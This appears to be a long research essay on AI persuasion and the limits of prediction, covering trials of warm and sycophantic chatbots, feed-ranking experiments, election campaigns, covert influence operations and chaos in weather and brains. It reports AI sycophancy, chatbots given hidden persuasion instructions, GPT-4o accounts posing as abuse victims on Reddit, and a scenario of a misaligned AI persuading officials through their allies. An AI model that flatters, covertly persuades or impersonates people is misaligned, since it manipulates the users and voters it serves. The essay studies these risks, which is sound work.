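They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. However, people with a warm version were an average of 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also ended the trial about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off.

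People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but despite the extra attachment, a month of these conversations did not detectably improve their emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is hard to interpret because 25% would show this pattern by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each equally likely to go up or down. The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

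Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the trial is better evidence of what they wanted than of how much they would have used the AI by choice. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm versions as a group.

Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed the memory. In open persuasion, too, having more information about the person added less than one might expect.

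An AI could become more habit-forming without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on the replies people prefer in a single conversation, which is when warmth is most appealing. Gausen warns that this may favour features that seem good at first but harm people in the long run. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28 on the steering vector's scale, where attachment peaked at 0.5.

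Trials so far do not clearly show that companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, create even stronger habits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either chatting to a companion or playing word games such as Wordle. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found a benefit over one week, most of which appeared after the first conversation.

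Longer studies are less encouraging but also less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that continued companionship predicted less human interaction, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. The study also did not randomly assign people to use the app, so it may be that people turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already weakening. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites other studies that link AI companionship to greater loneliness, and some in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

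### Flattery

Chatbots often agree with their users when they shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. This can strengthen a belief without offering any argument for it.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "add two each time", when the real rule is "each number is bigger than the last". A sycophantic AI offers another example that fits the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. This example fits both rules, so it can't expose the mistake, whereas 3, 7, 20 would because it fits only the real rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become too confident if they took such examples to be a fair sample. In the paper's experiment, people who worked on a number rule with an ordinary version of GPT became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds, although individual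 changes varied widely.

Flattery may also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal dilemmas every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI.

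Over three weeks, people with the agreeable AI became almost as willing to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Compared with the neutral AI, it narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people.

An earlier experiment with 800 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported that a flattering AI affected how people intended to treat others. The comparison group talked to an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as unjustified, so some of the difference may have come from criticism rather than flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including a neutral AI.

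When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Warning people about flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels and found that they changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them, so people can apparently know that an AI is flattering them and still be affected.

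### Choosing what people see

The recommender systems that fill social media feeds are the nearest thing in use to automated control of human behaviour. They work in a loop:

1. The system predicts how likely a user is to click on, share or keep watching each of the posts it could show.
2. It puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement near the top.
3. It records what the user does.
4. It uses the result to improve its next predictions.

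Someone who misses a flight and watches two videos of arguments at airports may be shown more of them for a week. The recommendation system can do this without any model of why they watched. Like a thermostat, it measures the result of each action and adjusts, but it is set up to increase engagement rather than hold it at a fixed level.

Because the loop measures engagement, it learns to change engagement. It doesn't normally measure what users believe, so any effect on their politics is a side effect. Experiments need to test the effects on engagement and politics separately.

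During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. In results published in 2023, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one reduced the time people spent on the platforms and changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Removing reshared posts or showing less content from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation either.

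Later researchers found ways to change feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. An LLM identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

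After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated supporters of the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". Those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly range from almost zero to 4 degrees. Seeing fewer or more of the posts had no significant effect on the time people spent on X. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

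*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Over six months, the researchers compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and another that added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). If polarisation follows a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person with the usual one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds made no difference. The alternatives had no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

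In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment on X, where users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 paid participants to use one or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same policy priorities as Republicans and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off changed neither.

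The table shows the effects on use and on attitudes side by side.

| Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off | Fell | No detectable effect |
| X: fewer hostile posts | No significant change | Opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Facebook, Reddit and X: five alternative feeds | −0.37, −0.20 and +0.32 minutes a day | Gap between ratings of the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
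| X: algorithm on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but no change in party loyalty or polarisation |
| X: algorithm off | No significant change | No detectable effect |

A feed can therefore keep people on a platform longer without changing their politics, or change their politics slightly without affecting how long they stay. Whoever controls the ranking has some influence over opinion and could use it deliberately. But the effects are small on average and fall far short of bringing a particular person to a particular belief.

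### Would longer trials find more?

In the experiment on X, the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. They would still see the accounts after returning to a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why earlier studies on Meta's platforms found no effect, since the participants had used the algorithm before the experiment began. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been different to start with, and would have responded differently to any algorithm.

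Opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, but political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works. The trials of warm AI offer some evidence that beliefs can change slowly. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on whether people thought AI systems were really conscious, but four weeks of conversations with a warm version increased that belief by about 5 points out of 100.

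But repetition can also weaken an effect. The same participants found the warm versions less engaging over time. Six months of altered feeds also produced only small changes. Stray and colleagues note that people usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so they suspect the effect had already levelled off. They also think the effect would be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people chose to post.

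If the effect has levelled off, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties would still have changed by about 1.5 degrees after ten years of an altered feed. If the effect kept growing by 1.5 degrees every six months, the change would be 30 degrees. A six-month trial cannot rule out growth at a rate between these two, and nobody has run a randomised feed experiment for close to ten years.

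## From experiments to whole populations

An experiment on persuasion starts with people who have agreed to take part. A campaign, a government or an AI that wants to move a whole population has to get people's attention first, and it loses more of them at each later step. The number of votes it gains is roughly:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × share who change their vote × share of changes that last − votes that opponents win back

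The table works through an illustration with invented figures and no opponents.

| Step | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Voters the campaign contacts | | 1,000,000 |
| Have a ten-minute chat with the AI | 2% | 20,000 |
| Change their vote because of it | 10% | 2,000 |
| Have not changed back by election day | 40% | 800 |

If all 800 switched from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points if everyone voted. That could decide a very close election. An opponent with an equally good AI might win all 800 back.

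The shares are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the total. But a more persuasive AI mainly improves the last two. Even if it permanently won over everyone it talked to, it would gain at most 20,000 votes, because the other 980,000 people would never have talked to it. Simon therefore calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

The 10% and 40% figures are plausible for some issues. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chat with an LLM raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. About 5 of those points remained five weeks later. Votes for well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions on college fees, so 10% would be a high estimate for a presidential election.

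### Getting people to talk

Most participants in persuasion experiments are paid to have the conversation. To find out what happens when they aren't, Chen's team bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. The second offered $1 to take part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote at least two messages.

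Political campaigns have used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the team of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, did this even though he is "personally pretty against AI". A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Some chatbots only answer questions and record what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds.

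NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives reply rates from Vector Political, a company that runs such systems. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a search for signs that AI is persuading people outside experiments, gives figures for another campaign. The table gives each rate as a share of everyone contacted.

| Method | Responded | Had a longer exchange |
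|---|---|---|
| Meta advert offering $1 | 1.2% | 0.9% (at least two messages) |
| Vector Political's texts | 5–10% | 0.5–2% (at least ten texts) |
| Another campaign's texts | 1.7% | 0.2–0.3% (an hour or more) |

The 2% in the illustration is therefore optimistic. With 0.25% instead, the campaign would gain 100 votes.

The people who do respond may also be harder to persuade than participants in experiments. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those recruited through Prolific, the survey platform.

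AI could make the competition for voters' attention worse. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes gets five political texts a day, finds them very annoying and can't tell who sends them. If chatbots make texting cheaper for every campaign, voters will probably get more messages and answer a smaller share of them.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen's team estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional advertising. Simon cites a later version of the paper that puts the top of the range at $75. The calculation is:

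cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share persuaded

The first Meta campaign cost $3.68 per conversation, including about 5 cents to run the AI. If 5% of participants are still persuaded a month later, the cost per person still persuaded is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Paying participants $1 reduced this to $53. Recruiting people on Prolific was cheapest, at $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per person still persuaded.

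For advertising, the researchers used the price of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip, which political practitioners put at about 5 cents per view. A persuasive video had also produced an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in ordinary viewing, and used the lowest answer, 1%. At that rate, an advert persuades 0.05% of its viewers, so persuading one person costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

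The experts' median answer was 14%, which would bring the cost down to about $7. The researchers assumed that chatbots would be just as persuasive outside the experiment as in it. If the typical expert is right, the comparison is much too favourable to AI. However, the experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models are probably more persuasive. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who supports a policy in a survey because of the message, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

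Almost all of the $74 is spent getting someone to talk to the AI. If the AI were free to run, the cost would only fall to about $73. Cheaper computing will therefore save little for a campaign that has to pay to reach people, though a more persuasive model would help.

The number of people who can be reached and who respond limits persuasion, as does money. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. If the paid Meta advert reached 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade 57,000 people, or 0.04% of those who saw it.

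### Persuasion inside everyday chats

A company that runs a popular chatbot can already reach its users without recruiting them through adverts. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok had 121 million daily users between them in March 2025, and the number has grown since. Such a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side.

Such a chatbot still needs a suitable opportunity to persuade people. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler approach, and found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had only about a 1-point effect.

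1. They built an AI assistant with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it.
2. Participants used it for four weeks, so that it became familiar. Their trust in it rose slightly.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for the next eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.
4. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation.
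5. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs, money or AI, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, but basic income had come up in only about 3.4% of conversations. The AI would have had even fewer chances to raise immigration, which came up in 0.3% of conversations, or abortion, which came up in 0.04%.

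The hidden arguments were rare, but that does not fully explain their small effect. Among people who received at least one of the intended arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A likely reason is that the hidden arguments were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The AI could have made longer arguments, but people would have been more likely to notice.

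Some users still noticed the attempt to persuade them. On five-point scales, users of the persuasive version rated it 0.13 points higher on whether it was trying to persuade them, and they were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. These differences are small, but a company would have to weigh them against an equally small political gain.

However, a small effect on everybody can produce more votes than a large effect on a few. Suppose that all 1,000,000 voters in the illustration use the same company's chatbot. A 1-point effect would change 10,000 minds, and if 40% of the changes lasted, 4,000 would remain, five times the 800 from the advertised chats. That estimate is very uncertain. The researchers' 95% range for the effect runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, and participants were paid to use the assistant on an issue chosen to be easy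 to influence. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train the model to be more persuasive.

The news story and suggested topics are a warning about personal agents, which can do things for their users between conversations. An agent that chooses someone's news or summarises their email has more chances to raise a subject than a chatbot that waits for a question.

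### The 2026 US midterms

Shortly before the midterm elections, Americans rarely asked Claude whom to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% (roughly 25) asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up 0.002% (about five).

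Political use rose sharply as voting approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds the same pattern and quotes a New York Times report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them in.

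People were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when it concerned a judge or a ballot measure. Voters usually know little about these contests, and an answer from a chatbot may be the only thing they read about a candidate. So a biased chatbot could probably have more influence over who becomes a county judge than over who becomes a senator. Because the voter has already asked for help, the chatbot wouldn't need to start a political conversation.

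Tadepalli looked for signs that AI had changed how people voted, and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

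This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. The 800 votes in the illustration changed the margin by 0.16 points, which would be impossible to detect with a polling error of four points. The Republicans might also have done slightly worse without the adverts. And the failure of an AI-generated advert is weak evidence about conversations, where AI has been most persuasive in experiments.

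### Covert campaigns

The best-known test of AI persuasion among people who had not agreed to an experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there that used GPT-4o. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors only rated how persuasive the arguments were, GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile.

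The AI lied about who it was, posing in different comments as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lies make it more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too.

It is less realistic in another way, because people on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, so the experiment avoided the hardest step in the chain. A percentile also only ranks an account against other users. If most of them hardly ever persuade anyone, an account can beat 98% of them and still fail most of the time. The ranking also doesn't show how long anyone's new opinion lasted.

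Governments have used AI to run covert campaigns on ordinary audiences. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian group ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Local employees produced much of the centre's published research, and apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

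Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts one of the hoaxes, in which the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to refer to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. Peruvian and Polish media ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI does not take their claims of success at face value.

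The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) also reports that the Iranian operators wrote as seven invented journalists. They placed nearly 100 articles and posted batches of social media comments, but few people responded to the comments.

OpenAI rates how far such operations spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It gave its first 5 to the Russian operation, a 4 to the Iranian articles and a 2 to the comments. A month after these ratings came out, Tadepalli called such operations "hilariously" ineffective, but relied on OpenAI's first report, in which none of the five operations scored above 2. The October ratings show that such operations are no longer always ineffective at spreading, but the scale doesn't measure how many people believe a story or act on it.

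AI also seems to have played a modest part. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI says both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Across the 30 operations it has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, because the outlets already had an audience.

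### What the missing evidence could hide

The known covert campaigns may be the clumsier ones, since a campaign that works may never be discovered. OpenAI can only report the operations it detects, and a group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no conversations for a company to inspect.

Hidden persuasion by a chatbot provider should be easier to find. Kalla's team points out that the bias has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. This works best if everyone gets similar answers. A chatbot that tried to persuade only selected users, after weeks of conversation, would be harder to detect because auditors would have to imitate those users convincingly.

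Evidence may also be missing because campaigns began using the technology so recently. Convos, a company that sells AI texting, told NPR that it worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Some campaigns avoid AI because a chatbot might say something false or offensive in the candidate's name. Those that do use it often keep quiet about it. The midterms therefore tested what a few cautious campaigns could do with new tools, which may be well short of what frontier models make possible.

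Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat expert persuaders in conversation, but Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small effects in the world. Linch places AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the widest sense, which includes building relationships, drawing attention and creating new ideologies. The two assessments are compatible, since a persuader who excels in conversation may still be bad at getting people to listen in the first place.

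The number of voters an AI can persuade may also be a poor measure of the danger. If a parliament is split 51 to 49, two members who change sides can reverse a decision that millions of voters could not. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers an AI that pursues its own goals and could influence one person through their close allies, their constituents and the social media they read, all at once. People often check a doubtful claim with someone they trust, but this would not help if the AI had already persuaded that person too.

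Attention may be easier to get from a single official, particularly one who already uses an AI assistant for work, and one success could be enough. But the persuader loses the benefit of large numbers. A 10% chance of changing each person's mind would change about 2,000 minds among 20,000 voters, but would leave a 90% chance of failure with a single minister. Months of daily contact could improve those odds by letting the AI learn from its mistakes. Experiments so far have mostly tested strangers with little at stake, so they provide very little evidence of how well this would work on a minister with advisers, rivals and a career to protect.

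## Limits that more intelligence would not remove

Many of the failures described so far may come from weak models, limited records or a lack of practice, which a more capable AI could correct. But any predictor, however intelligent, would face other obstacles: small errors grow, some facts are random or out of reach, people react to predictions about themselves, and the predictor is part of the world it predicts. The support for these limits ranges from mathematical proof to informed guesswork.

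### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small difference at the start becomes a large difference later because it keeps multiplying. If a measurement is wrong by δ at first, and the error grows at a constant rate λ, then after a time t:

error = δ × e^(λt)

A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is useful:

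T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm (ln), each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days, however many improvements came before it.

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every 1.5 days, so λ is about 0.46 per day (ln 2 ÷ 1.5), and an error of 3.2 degrees makes the forecast useless. An initial error of 0.1 degrees grows to that size in five doublings (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2).

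| Initial error | Doublings needed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 5 | 7.5 days |
| Ten times smaller | 8.3 | 12.5 days |
| A million times smaller | 24.9 | 37.4 days |

Ten times more accurate measurements therefore extend the forecast by about 5 days, and a million times more accurate ones extend it by about 30. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. A superintelligence could design better thermometers, but a forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error about 10^73 times smaller than 3.2 degrees. Temperature has no meaning at that precision, since it describes the average motion of many molecules.

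Chaos mostly limits predictions of detail. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

### Whether the weather has a fixed limit

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this implies. Palmer (2024) explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm double roughly every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Measuring smaller features removes smaller errors, but because those errors grow faster, each improvement extends the forecast by less than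 the last.

Palmer illustrates this with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and so on:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the forecast horizon, whereas under the simple formula a forecaster could forecast any date by starting with a small enough error.

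Simulations support Lorenz. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) started ten forecasts from conditions that differed by only a tenth of the real uncertainty at the time. After 15 days, the forecasts were about as different from one another as randomly chosen weather for the time of year. One predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warmer than normal on a date when the region was actually in a severe cold spell. The researchers estimate that cutting the initial uncertainty to a tenth would extend useful forecasts, then about 10 days long, by up to 5 days. That matches the example above, but they doubt that forecasts could be extended much further.

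When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether the limit could be proved rigorously from the equations of fluid flow. The usual figure of two weeks is rough. It goes back to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days, and some later simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern may often spoil regional forecasts before tiny errors have time to grow.

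AI weather models gave researchers a new way to test the idea. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting differences between forecasts 1,000 times smaller. These tiny differences grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz would have expected, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig later tested more AI models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026) and found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit, and in others the fast growth came only from numerical noise.

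So either the limit is partly an artefact of physics-based models, or the AI models are missing something real. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for the second in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained 12 AI models of identical design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. A model trained on complete data showed something very like it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

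Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time does so for 2.0 days, and small errors grow much faster in it. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small-scale motion without the rapidly growing errors that come with it. This improves their forecasts, but it also means that the slow growth of small errors in these models is little evidence of how errors grow in the real atmosphere.

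*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges Lorenz more directly. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast until its forecasts of past weather matched what had happened. This cut the error ten days ahead by an average of 86% across 732 starting times, and in a smaller set of cases the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could do this in real time, because the method requires the later weather. But if the right starting conditions exist at all, the limit might be much longer than two weeks.

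The researchers now doubt that interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This gave a 76% improvement over ten days, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions. The adjustments to the starting conditions may therefore have been compensating for flaws in the model. When the researchers accepted one of these adjustments only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the benefit to GraphCast fell from 79% to 31% on a related measure. They say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (tailoring the model to one particular case) begins.

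The logarithmic formula holds for any system whose errors grow at a steady rate. Meteorologists widely accept that the atmosphere has a stricter limit, but they have not settled where it lies or whether it is absolute.

### What nobody can observe

Chaos needs an initial error to amplify, and physics guarantees one. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle puts a minimum on the product of two uncertainties, a particle's position and its momentum:

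uncertainty in position × uncertainty in momentum ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is a tiny constant of nature. The principle describes the states a particle can be in, not errors in measurement, so a better instrument does not help. Laplace's intelligence needs to know the exact position and motion of everything, and quantum physics does not allow anyone to know both.

Quantum theory also gives only probabilities for many events. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has an even chance of decaying within the hour, and two identical atoms can decay at different times. Some physicists think hidden causes determine when each atom decays, but in the best-known theory of this kind, nobody can learn enough about those causes to predict the decay better than quantum theory does. This limit is very well established.

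People can deliberately use randomness to make their choices unpredictable. If someone chooses rock, paper or scissors with a quantum random number generator, any opponent, however intelligent, will win a third of the rounds on average. The opponent can do better only by tampering with the generator or seeing its output before playing.

Most of the information missing from predictions of human affairs is much more ordinary, such as what was said in a conversation that nobody recorded. Better sensors or more surveillance could supply some of it, so an AI with enough access could partly overcome this limit. Information that left no trace cannot be recovered. The chance events in conception that limited the Dutch birth forecasts fall somewhere between information that could be collected and information that is permanently lost.

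Storing even one digit about each of the around 10^27 molecules in a room would take far more memory than all the world's computers have. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that the second law of thermodynamics prevents any superintelligence from tracking the ordinary heat motion of atoms. It argues that a being that could track single molecules could let fast ones through a gate and keep slow ones back, making one side of a box hot and the other cold without doing any work, which the law forbids. This slightly overstates the limit, because physicists generally think that the being would fail only because it has to spend energy on erasing its records. The law would then allow it to track molecules, as long as it spent that energy.

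### Does the brain have a ceiling?

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, even for a superintelligence.

Atomic randomness can set this ceiling only if the random motions of atoms change what a protein does, and that change alters the timing of a neuron's firing, then the activity of a network, and finally what the person does. If the disturbances average out at any of these steps, they will not affect behaviour.

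AI Impacts reviews evidence that single neurons can fire chaotically, both in equations and in experiments, and that small networks can too. For example, when a light flashes at a retina fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

The evidence is weaker for molecules and for the whole brain. The review found no known case of molecules in the human brain amplifying quantum effects, although some molecules in plants and birds do. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity recorded from the scalp is chaotic or just noisy. Activity during epileptic seizures is clearly chaotic, with errors that double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and so grow a thousandfold in 3 to 5 seconds.

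The review still concludes that nobody can completely predict or control a brain's dynamics. That is very likely true of every electrical pulse in 86 billion neurons, but behaviour may still be predictable, because irregular parts can produce regular behaviour. For example, the molecules in a tyre move at random, but the pressure stays steady. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014), the 40,000 neurons that control a heart are reliable enough to keep it beating for a decade or more after a transplant, without help from the recipient's nervous system. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smells normally fires chaotically but settles into a regular pattern when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

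Irregular firing may even have a function. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help brains work out probabilities. If so, chaos would help people reach sensible and fairly predictable judgements.

People's answers are also much steadier than we might expect from a chaotic brain. Participants in Park's study gave the same answer two weeks later about 80% of the time. Chaos probably matters most when someone is nearly undecided. A tiny disturbance might tip a person who likes tea and coffee equally, but it won't make someone who hates coffee order it.

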